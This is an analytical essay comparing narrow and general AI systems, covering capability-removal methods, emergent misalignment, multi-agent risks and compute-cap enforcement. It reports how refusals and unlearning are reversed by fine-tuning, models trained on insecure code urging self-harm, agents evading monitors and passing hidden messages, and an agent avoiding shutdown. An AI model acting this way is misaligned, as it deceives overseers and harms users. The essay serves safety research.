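Larger and smaller models can also share a job. In *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026), a larger model writes a program that can call on a small one to interpret text. On tasks where the program included such calls, the success rate was 29 to 48 percent, depending on the larger model, compared with 0 to 14 percent for a comparable agent without the small model. Dividing work among several agents is less promising. Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, found that a single small model with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams of small models added expense for little gain.

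### Which work suits which system

Narrow systems do best when the inputs have a fixed form, there is plenty of data and everyone agrees what counts as success. Predicting protein structures and forecasting the weather meet all three conditions, as do many of the simple model calls an AI agent makes. Much of medicine meets only the first two, because a doctor may have to work out what the question is before answering it.

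General systems are more useful when a problem is new, when the solution comes from another field, or when a task requires coordinating many steps. In a small example from the home-automation test, the local model wrote ordinary Python about as well as Anthropic's models did, but fell behind mostly on the software's own unusual rules, which it had to apply from explanations and examples in the instructions. A specialist trained on that software might have closed the gap, but only for that software.

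The division between work that suits narrow systems and work that requires general ones changes over time. Programming contests have fixed inputs and a very clear measure of success, yet a general model overtook the specialized one there. A clear measure of success helps developers train general models as well as narrow ones.

### What a narrow-only policy would give up

Companies would probably lose little by using narrow systems for simple, repetitive work. Narrow systems would often save them money, so few companies would have a reason to break a rule that restricted them to such systems.

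The loss is larger for work with many steps. Suppose specialists can handle 60 percent of an agent's calls, as Belcak and colleagues estimate for one agent they examine, and that a task takes five calls. If the calls were independent, specialists could handle all five in only about 8 percent of tasks (0.6^5). Real calls aren't independent, so the true figure is likely to be higher, but the share of tasks specialists can complete alone is still much smaller than the share of calls they can handle. A person could handle the remaining calls, but that would lose the time that Gwern expects competitors to save.

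In mathematics, relying on narrow systems might mean losing the ability to solve some of the hardest problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics solved four of the six problems and came within a point of a gold medal. A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five. By 2026, according to OpenAI's Pachocki, the company's models were solving problems that mathematicians had not yet solved.

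A narrow-only policy would have ruled out those general models, but not necessarily all of their results. Software can check formal proofs with complete reliability, which gives specialised systems the clear measure of success they need. Judging by the Olympiad record, specialised provers could probably do much of the same work on well-defined problems, somewhat later. They would be less likely to find ideas in distant fields or to connect a mathematical result to a use in engineering.

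The benefits are also hard to separate from the danger, because by Pachocki's account OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics and cybersecurity together. Someone who supports a narrow-only policy could accept the loss in mathematics to avoid the hacking. But a government that feared its rivals would have reason to break the rule for both the mathematics and the hacking.

These comparisons also tend to leave out how much specialists depend on general models. Many specialists begin as general models, as o1-ioi did, and Belcak and colleagues suggest training small specialists to imitate a large general model. If nobody could build new general models, developers would have to base new specialists of this kind on old general models.

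### A fair comparison

None of these comparisons held compute and data equal. A test that held both equal could start with 10^23 FLOP and about 580 billion tokens of text from ten fields. That is the right amount of text for one general model of 29 billion parameters, according to the formulas for training compute.

A second team would get the same budget and text but train ten specialists, one for each field. Each specialist would get 10^22 FLOP, enough to train a model of about 9 billion parameters on its field's 58 billion tokens three times over. A third team would spend half its budget on a shared general model and the other half on turning copies of it into ten specialists. At MIRI's price, the compute for all three teams would cost about $300,000.

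The testers would then give every team the same inference compute. Since the specialists in the second team are a third of the size, they could write about three times as much before answering. The tasks should include familiar problems within each field, new kinds of problem in the same fields, and projects that need several fields at once. The specialists would need a person or a program to coordinate them on those projects, and the testers should count that work too. The teams could repeat the test with ten and a hundred times as much compute, to see whether the gap between them grows.

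If separately trained specialists matched a general system even on projects that span several fields, a narrow-only policy would sacrifice little, and few people would gain by breaking it. If they matched it only within their own fields, the loss would depend on how much valuable work spans more than one field. If only specialists made from a shared general model did well, a government that wanted good narrow systems would have to let somebody train a general one first.

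## How a model is made narrow, and whether it stays narrow

The way developers make a narrow model determines whether a general one has to exist first, and how hard it is for someone else to widen the model again. There are four main methods:

1. Train a new network on data from one domain only.
2. Train a general model, but filter dangerous subjects out of its training data.
3. Remove abilities from a finished general model, by pruning (deleting parts of the network) or by unlearning (further training meant to destroy particular knowledge).
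4. Distil one skill from a general model into a smaller one.

Filtering the training data produces a general model that lacks knowledge of certain subjects. A language model trained without virology papers can still draft contracts and write code, so a rule against general systems would still forbid it. The other methods can produce fully narrow models, but pruning, unlearning and distillation all need a general model to start from.

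### Training on one domain

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold and GraphCast on data from their own fields, but most specialised language models are general models that a developer has fine-tuned. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether starting from a general model is just convenient, or whether a network sometimes can't learn a narrow skill without broader training.

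The experiment used an artificial puzzle. Each example contains 64 zeros and ones and four switches, and each switch has its own four fixed positions among the 64. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether that switch's four positions contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions combined. The network has to learn each switch's positions from examples with correct answers.

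Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the 16-position task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture of that task and the four easier ones, and 27 of these learned the 16-position task, typically within 200 million examples.

The hard task is difficult to learn on its own because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than a coin toss. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The easier tasks let the network find each group of four separately and then combine the results.

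A model may therefore be unable to learn some narrow skills if it practises nothing else. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The extra tasks in the puzzle were also closely related to the hard one. By analogy, a chemistry model might need to practise arithmetic first, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would need to learn history.

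### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model that anyone can download. As a safer stand-in for the most dangerous knowledge, they used facts about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The filter had three steps:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects.
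2. A simple program searched all the training text and flagged any document with at least two of the terms. It flagged 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training.
3. In the strong version, the team threw out every flagged document. In the weak version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the final stage of training and let nearly half of them back in.

Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used in training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using filtered data for some and unfiltered data for others. By the rule of 6, training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

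The standard test did not reliably measure what the models had failed to learn. It is multiple choice with four options, and always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored close to chance in that format, and filtering did not lower their scores in unrelated subjects.

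The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes harmful material.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model on harmless Wikipedia text | No change | Soon stops working |
| Fine-tune it on the missing subject | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way more than ten times sooner |
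| Put a text containing the answer in the prompt | The model answers well | The model still fails |
| Fine-tune it and supply the text | Defeated | Defeated |

The second test used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original training. It took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $50 at the H100 price implied by MIRI's estimates. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. The dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, which might stop a lone amateur but would hardly stop a government.

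The models were also small and weak by current standards, and multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a dangerous project. The team tried to strengthen the defence by adding false biology to the training text, but the models often did better on the test, perhaps because they still learned from it how biologists write.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. If they are right, hacking will probably be harder to filter out than virology, because much of it is ordinary programming skill applied to a bad purpose.

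Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. They tested the method by filtering out medical content. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

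Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the dangerous models are large. But larger models also relearned the missing subject with less text relative to the amount they were originally trained on.

### Removing abilities from a finished model

Pruning is harder because skills can share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of the odd-or-even puzzle and tried to keep one and delete the other. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this harmed the skill they wanted, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. Even after they deleted as many as they could, a little more training often brought back part of the unwanted skill. In other networks, pruning fully removed the unwanted skill. The result depended on the random numbers that training started from.

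Deleting neurons worked better after extra training that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. More neurons could then be deleted, and the unwanted skill did not come back.

Their experiment on a real language model was less conclusive. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise in the programming language Python, then retrained it briefly. Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least useful for Python, so the skill doesn't seem to be located in a separate part of the model. They never checked whether the pruned model had lost its other abilities, so it isn't known whether the model became narrow or only smaller.

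Unlearning methods have often failed to withstand attempts to reverse them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried several ways of leaving them without knowledge of biology. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring each model's knowledge of biology back to normal.

| Method | Biology text needed to undo it |
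|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a leading method called RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to a removable part of the network | 92 million tokens |

The last method, Shilov and colleagues' own, reserves part of the network for biology before training begins. Text labelled as biology can change only the reserved part, which the developers set to zero after training. Its main advantage over filtering is that labelling mistakes do less harm, because unlabelled biology text still tends to change mostly the reserved part. The method slows training on everything else by about 6 percent.

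None of these numbers is large in absolute terms. By the rule of 6, training this model on 92 million tokens takes 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or about six minutes on one H100.

### Distilling one skill

Michaud and colleagues also compared ways of making a small specialist. For both handwritten digits and Python, pruning a larger network and retraining it worked better than distillation or training from scratch at the same network size and amount of data. They call the Python result tentative because they did not fully tune each method.

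Distillation may still be the better choice for safety, because a distilled model starts blank and learns only from its teacher's outputs, whereas a pruned model keeps parameters from the general model and whatever they still contain. Rathi and Radford describe work in which Lee and others used unlearning to suppress an ability in the teacher, then trained a new student to imitate the teacher. The student performed about as well as a model trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, however, these students had at most 500 million parameters, and the attempts to restore the ability lasted no more than 500 steps.

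### Why refusals do not make a model narrow

A much cheaper option is to tell a general model to discuss only cooking, or to train it to refuse questions about anything else. Customers might not notice the difference, but the model's other abilities are still in its parameters. A user may be able to bring them out with a cleverly worded prompt, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

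Rathi and Radford, like OpenAI's Pachocki, think that later training mostly uses abilities a model gained in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study that describes what fine-tuning adds as a "wrapper" around abilities that barely change.

Refusals are still useful when a company controls access to its model and can watch for abuse. They also work well alongside filtering. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one.

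### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a general model behaves everywhere else. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It advised users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards to illustrate the effect, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

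Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o, but consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The affected models' general behaviour got measurably worse only late in training, after they had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average, so a developer could often avoid the problem by stopping early. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, changing the learning schedule, but found no schedule that clearly improved general behaviour while teaching the narrow task equally well.

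Other researchers have found the effect in smaller models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports it in every model and domain tested, with 17 to 35 percent of answers misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter model to 0.001 for a 27-billion-parameter one, with no clear relation to size. All eight models had well under 200 billion parameters, so these results don't rule out a stronger effect in very large models.

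Whether a model appears misaligned depends heavily on the test. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on Betley's eight questions, although they had become noticeably more discriminatory. Small details of the training data can also affect the results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes an apparently instant cure for misalignment largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. Real cures may also exist, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small amount of harmless fine-tuning can reverse misalignment.

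In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately used bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Fine-tuning on good answers rarely had the same result, so a hospital that trains a model on correct advice runs a much smaller risk. But such a model can still go wrong outside its specialty, where its owner has little reason to check. Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that a student model can pick up misalignment from its teacher, so distillation may not remove the problem.

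### What tests of narrowness can show

If a supposedly narrow model fails all of 1,000 randomly chosen chemistry questions, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it would solve fewer than 0.3 percent of similar questions asked in the same way. The result doesn't cover other subjects, better prompts, or what the model could do after more training. Domingues and colleagues cite a study in which models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

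A stricter test is to try to restore the missing ability, as O'Brien's and Shilov's teams did. A successful attempt shows how little effort this can take. If the attempt fails, somebody with a better method might still succeed, so O'Brien and colleagues say their attacks give only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave.

Training records can provide stronger evidence that a model is narrow than any test of the finished model. If an inspector can confirm that a forecasting model has processed only weather data, there is no need to test its knowledge of viruses. Records are less convincing for a model trained on filtered data, because filters make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's classifier can catch 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only at a setting where more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. The missed 2 percent could matter, since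 larger models can learn more from a few examples.

Even a perfect filter removes only memorised knowledge. In the open-book test, the filtered models answered well because they could still read the texts they were given, and a model with a search engine can find such texts itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine without the model. This is reasonable when the person needs a single fact, but less so when an agent can find fifty papers and combine them into a plan. The operator can cut off the agent's internet access, but that restriction is part of the software around the model, so anyone who copies the weights can leave it out.

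### What would show that narrowness lasts

A convincing experiment would start with narrow models made by each of the four methods, all large enough to do useful work. Several independent teams would get the full weights, a search tool and a library of text. They would try to give each model a particular ability outside its domain, and record the compute, data and expert time they needed. They would then do the same with an untrained network of the same design and with the best general model available for anyone to download.

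If teaching a narrow model an ability took as much effort as teaching it to the blank network, the model would really lack that ability and would give an attacker no head start. On present evidence, a model trained only on data like GraphCast's might pass this test in most subjects, but a language model treated with RMU would almost certainly fail.

A less demanding standard would be that the narrow model is a worse starting point than the general models available for download, since an attacker would then ignore it. Many narrow models could probably meet this standard today. A successful ban on new general models would make it harder to meet, because the existing general models would become outdated and the newest narrow models might become the best starting point available.

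The teams would also need to repeat the work at several model sizes. If the compute needed to restore an ability rose at least as fast as the compute needed to train the model, narrowness achieved in small models would probably last in large ones. If it rose more slowly, as Rathi and Radford's results suggest, narrowness would give less protection as models grew, and developers would have to guard a narrow model's weights almost as carefully as a general model's.

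## Whether narrow systems are safer, alone and in combination

If a developer makes a model narrow and nobody manages to widen its abilities again, the safety gained depends on which harm one is worried about and what the model is connected to.

### What a single narrow system cannot do

Narrowness protects most against the risk of a system escaping human control. To avoid being switched off, an agent would have to recognise that people intend to switch it off, plan a way around them, mislead them while carrying out the plan, and find money or another computer to run on. These steps require knowledge of several unrelated fields. A model that only predicts protein shapes has none of this knowledge, and would not gain it by getting better at predicting them. Even Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, which warns against ignoring the risks of narrower systems, treats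 loss of control as dependent on AGI.

Narrowness does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a person can supply whatever the model lacks. A narrow system can also still make ordinary mistakes within its domain, such as giving a wrong drug dose, and can have side effects even when it works well. Transformer gives the example of machine translation, which has upended the job market for translators.

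A system that only persuades people is an awkward case because its task is narrow, but the people it persuades can do anything, including handing over money and passwords. Transformer cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose extreme flattery may have played a part in several suicides. GPT-4o is a general model, so this example is stronger evidence that a single ability can do harm than that a narrow system can.

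### Dangerous specialists

Transformer argues that an expert who wants to build a new biological weapon doesn't need AGI, only a model with powerful biological abilities. The same goes for large cyberattacks, and for helping an amateur build a dirty bomb. AI has improved unevenly, with models far better than people at some things and far worse at others. If that continues, the first risks to whole societies may come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest.

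The logic is sound, but the essay contains no data on how dangerous any specialised model is. One of the few test cases, the large protein model xTrimoPGLM, did not seem much riskier than its predecessors, but a single model is weak evidence about later ones.

Narrowness probably helps more against misuse by amateurs than by experts. A general model that can design a toxin may also explain how to make it, what equipment to buy and what to do when a step fails. A narrow model that produces only the design is of little use to an amateur, who needs all of that help, but it may be as useful as the general model to an expert, who needs only the design.

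A supporter of narrow systems could also reply that a few specialised models are easier to guard. Suppose one person in a million would use a biology model to hurt people. A chatbot with 500 million users would have about 500 such people, and their conversations would be hard to find among the enormous number of harmless ones. A design tool with 5,000 registered scientists would most likely have none, and its owner could check every user. The owner could also keep detailed records without intruding on anyone's private life.

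This argument is good when a company runs the model on its own machines, though it is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because attackers would try to join the 5,000 and scientists are better able than most people to act on an answer. It no longer holds once somebody publishes or steals the weights. Narrow models can also be cheap to train, so the number of groups to watch may not stay small.

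A policy that allowed only narrow systems might favour attackers for a time. Finding a flaw in a program is a technical problem with a clear measure of success, which suits a narrow system. Deciding how a hospital should keep running during an attack takes many kinds of judgement. If causing harm mostly involves problems of the first kind and limiting it mostly involves problems of the second, narrow systems would help attackers before they helped defenders.

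### Ngo's objection to dividing the work

In Drexler's services model, many bounded systems together can do whatever a general agent could. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are easier to make safe but hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

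Ngo doubts that people can divide complex tasks into separate parts. To write his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations and reading, and revise it as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepts that a powerful AI may have parts inside it, but he objects to requiring that people specify or even understand each part's role, because training a whole system at once usually finds a better division than people do.

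Even where the work divides neatly, many services would need the same basic abilities, just as people use the same memory and reasoning for almost everything they do. Ngo expects that building these abilities once, in an AGI that picks up new tasks quickly, would be more efficient than training each service separately.

He also argues that if the services did come first, competition would push companies to link them. A chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI suggests, or on how another carries it out, has no reason to stay in the job. Without her, the company is a chain of AI systems with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Someone also has to combine the services for each new task. An overseer program that could do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow plans over long periods. If it had goals of its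 own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

Drexler has partly answered this. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that removing people in this way is dangerous, and considers it more relevant than the other threats. He generally sees agents as "a class of service-providing products" that customers can choose to buy, as quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, and thinks progress doesn't depend on them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, each handling one part of the planning. If so, they would disagree only about how well such a divided overseer could compete.

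Events since 2019 have mostly supported Ngo's view of competition, because the largest companies chose general models. But in the home-automation test, a leading model could hand small local models everything except planning and writing code without lowering the success rate. That supports the case for specialist models, but it leaves the planning with a general model, which is where Ngo expected the danger to be.

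Ngo expects that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a single agent. His main worry is that it would not last, because somebody would eventually build a unified agent that overtook it.

### General ability from a network of limited agents

In Ngo's account, somebody builds the overseer. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general ability could appear without anyone deciding to build it. They call the result "patchwork AGI".

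Many companies release agents with different skills and tools, and common technical standards let these agents find one another and exchange work. An agent that can't do a task passes it to one that can, or splits it up. As connections become easier to make, the network can do more and more of what people do, until it can do nearly all of it, although no single agent can. This might happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduces a much better coordinating program. People might also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives.

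Nobody could point to the day when such a system arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. Another sign would be a cluster of agents that stay in constant close contact, which they call an "intelligence core". They propose four layers of protection and are frank about the problems with each:

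| Layer | Examples | Problem they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | A closed trading environment with guarded exits, small taxes on each exchange between agents, automatic halts | Every exit that makes the market useful is also a way out for a dangerous system |
| Safety of each agent | Tests before entry, a reliable off switch, a separate enclosure for each agent | Strict containment may not be fully possible |
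| Monitoring | Mapping who works with whom, human overseers, staged attacks | Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed alarm level |
| Regulation | Liability for groups of agents, insurance, limits on how much computing power one group can gather | Powerful people, or the agents themselves, may capture the bodies in charge |

Most of this does not exist yet. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that if nobody designs a closed environment, agents will by default take part in the ordinary economy. The third layer also looks hard to build. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a detailed design for an economy of agents, acknowledges that it can monitor single agents and pairs but cannot detect an intelligence core.

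Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. An operator can record, slow down or close the channels that agents use to exchange messages, but nobody can reliably interpret the internal reasoning of a large model. This is the best safety argument for a collection of systems, and it applies even if the systems aren't narrow.

The hypothesis is still speculative. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that a group of agents can do things that one of them probably could not, but those agents were copies of general models. Tomašev and colleagues require only that their agents fall short of AGI, and some are general-purpose assistants. It is much less clear that a network of protein models, weather models and spam filters would ever become general by exchanging messages.

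### How groups of systems fail

Groups of AI systems can do harm without becoming generally intelligent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that is worse for some of them than it needed to be, and better for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as competitors fixing prices.

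To study miscoordination between specialised models, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described each scene, and the two models acting as drivers had to clear a path. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while a pair without the fine-tuning failed in 2.

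Each specialist was following the rules it had learned, so a tester who examined it alone would have found nothing wrong. The models are old, however, and the problem is easy to fix once someone knows about it, since the cars could agree on a side. The failure came from incompatible rules, and a narrow range of tasks would not have caused it by itself. Two general models that had learned different customs could fail in the same way.

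As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. The best model kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of runs.

Collusion provides the best real-world evidence about truly narrow systems. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. These programs only set prices, using information such as past sales prices, competitors' prices and the weather. Profit margins rose by 28 percent in places with two competing stations, and by 9 percent across all places with competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices high. A regulator who tested any one program alone could have missed this, because the harm occurs only when two of them compete.

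Collusion also makes it harder for an operator to supervise a network by reading its messages. In another study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed a hidden message to another model without an equally capable overseer noticing 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5. A narrow model that can return only a few numbers has much less room to hide a message than an agent that exchanges ordinary text.

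Hammond and colleagues deliberately leave out most of the benefits of using many systems, and any risk that a single system would pose in much the same way. They therefore show that groups of systems have dangers of their own, but not whether these are greater than the dangers of one general system.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a simple proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. If a forbidden result requires two abilities and two agents have one each, neither agent can produce the result alone, but together they can. An inspector therefore has to check the abilities the agents have between them. A computer can do this quickly if somebody has listed every rule by which abilities combine. That list is short for a program that books travel, but nobody has one for biology or hacking. Spera, who works for a company and has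 a provisional patent on a method for checking such combinations, acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) measures how often add-on skills for AI agents are safe individually but dangerous together. If one skill can read a user's files and another can send data over the internet, an agent with both could leak the files. An automatic scanner checked 211,575 pairs of skills that it had passed individually, and flagged 22 percent of the pairs. The scanner is designed to be cautious, and when people reviewed a sample of its warnings, they judged only about 18 percent valid. This suggests that roughly 4 percent of all the pairs are dangerous. At that rate, an agent with 20 skills chosen at random would have about eight dangerous pairs out of 190.

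Safety verification has a deeper limit when agents can run programs, because no method can tell for every such agent whether it is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the first program finishes, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, a method exists, but in the worst cases it would take impossibly long.

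This result means that no single method can verify every agent, but a developer can still choose a design simple enough to check. It applies to a single general agent with a computer as much as to a group. It does favor narrow models, because a model that reads one file, returns another and can't run programs does a fixed amount of computation and stops.

### Three narrow models and a coordinating program

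Tomašev and colleagues give an example of where these problems arise. A company wants reports on other firms' finances. Model B searches for news and company accounts, model C extracts figures such as revenue from them, and model D analyses the trends. A coordinator, A, passes work between them and assembles the report. None of the three models can produce a financial analysis alone.

Whether the whole system is still narrow depends mostly on A. A could be an ordinary script that always calls B, then C, then D, and puts the results into a template, or it could be a general language model that chooses which model to call and when.

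| | Script | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans the steps | A programmer, once | The coordinator, for every request |
| Possible orders of up to ten calls | 1 | 88,572 |
| How to give it a different job | Rewrite the script | Type a new request |

With the script, the programmer did the planning before the system ran. The whole system is more capable than any of its parts, but it still does one job. With a language model as coordinator, A does the planning, and a user could ask the same system to find a hospital's staff, extract their email addresses and work out whom to approach first. B, C and D are as narrow as before. If one judges generality by how many tasks outsiders can request, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues do, the first system is narrow and the second is general.

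Suppose that C also reads the company's own confidential accounts. B can then send queries to the internet while C can read secrets, which is the dangerous pair from the study of skills. In the script, information flows only from B to C to D, so a secret figure can't end up in a search query. The language model, however, might put one there just to make the search more precise. It might also obey an instruction planted in a company's published accounts. In the script, such an instruction could at worst corrupt a figure, provided that C can return only numbers.

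D needs care in either version. In the original example, D writes and runs its own code, and a model that can run any code isn't narrow in any useful sense. The company could replace D with a fixed set of calculations, which would lose some flexibility but allow an inspector to check the whole system.

There are also intermediate designs. A small model could learn to choose among a dozen approved sequences, so the system would do some planning as it runs but couldn't create a new sequence. The company could also keep the general coordinator and block all searches once the system has read the confidential accounts. Each restriction makes the system safer but limits what a user can ask of it. This is Ngo's dilemma on a small scale. The restricted version is probably good enough for routine financial reports, but it would fail on a request nobody foresaw, and the company would then be tempted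 to put the language model back.

### What would show that a collection is safer

A fair comparison should hold usefulness constant, since a system that does less is nearly always safer. Researchers could build the same office service in three versions: one general agent, a set of narrow models joined by a script, and the same narrow models under a general coordinator. They would first measure how many ordinary requests each version handles. Independent testers, given the same time and money for each version, would then try to make it leak secrets, do forbidden tasks or keep going after being told to stop.

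Before those attacks, another team would test every part separately and predict how the whole would fail. If its predictions were good, testing parts would be very useful, whatever has been proved about the worst case. The researchers should repeat this with more parts, because ten models form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty form over a million such groups. Large collections might be manageable if unforeseen failures grew only about as fast as the number of parts, but only small collections would be safe if failures grew as fast as the number of groups.

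If the scripted version handled nearly as many requests as the general agent and failed less often, that would be strong evidence for narrow systems in that kind of work. If only the version with a general coordinator handled that many, any gain in safety would come mostly from records, restricted tools and checks on what leaves the system, rather than from the narrow parts. A company could put those safeguards around a single general agent too.

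Laboratory tests would miss harms like the one in the German petrol market, which appeared only after many owners had bought similar programs. Regulators would need data from real markets before and after such systems arrived to find those harms, including markets where competitors share a supplier and markets where they don't.

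## Whether a cap can be enforced, and what it costs

A compute cap works only if people choose to obey it or expect inspectors to catch them when they don't. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) compare enforcement with collecting taxes. A tax code sets out what people owe, employers withhold some of it before paying wages, and auditors later look for unpaid tax. A cap needs equivalents of all three, because a written rule alone does little to make people comply.

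Enforcing a cap involves five jobs: counting the chips, bringing them together at monitored sites, checking what they run, restricting research that would weaken the cap, and responding to violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 possible measures by how close they are to use. The table sorts the main measures by job.

| Job | Works now | Needs engineering | Needs research, or is only a concept |
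|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Analysis of trade data | A registry of chips; software that checks a chip's location | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Concentrate them | Inspections; rough power monitoring | Limits on cluster size; control of chip factories | Chips that refuse fast connections outside an approved group |
| Check what they run | Recognising training when the owner cooperates | Recognising it when the owner doesn't | Counting FLOPs on the chip; proof of how a model was trained |
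| Restrict research | None | None | None |
| Respond to violations | Export controls; cutting off cloud customers | None | Remote switch-off; joint control by several governments |

### Counting and concentrating the chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because they come from a few factories, but chips already sold are harder to count. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies look for those using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data and whistleblowers.

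Software could also check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But an owner with something to hide could decline to install the software. Location tracking built into the hardware would be harder to refuse, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts it in the lowest class of readiness.

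The count also has to be nearly complete, because even a small share of the world's chips can be a large number. If the world had ten million H100s and inspectors found 99 percent of them, the missing 100,000 could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

Most of the world's AI computing power already sits in a small number of large data centres, which helps with the second job. Barnett would keep it that way by discouraging direct sales to small buyers, who could rent chips over the internet instead. Inspecting data centres requires no new technology, but it takes many people and can't be continuous. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared site by its heat.

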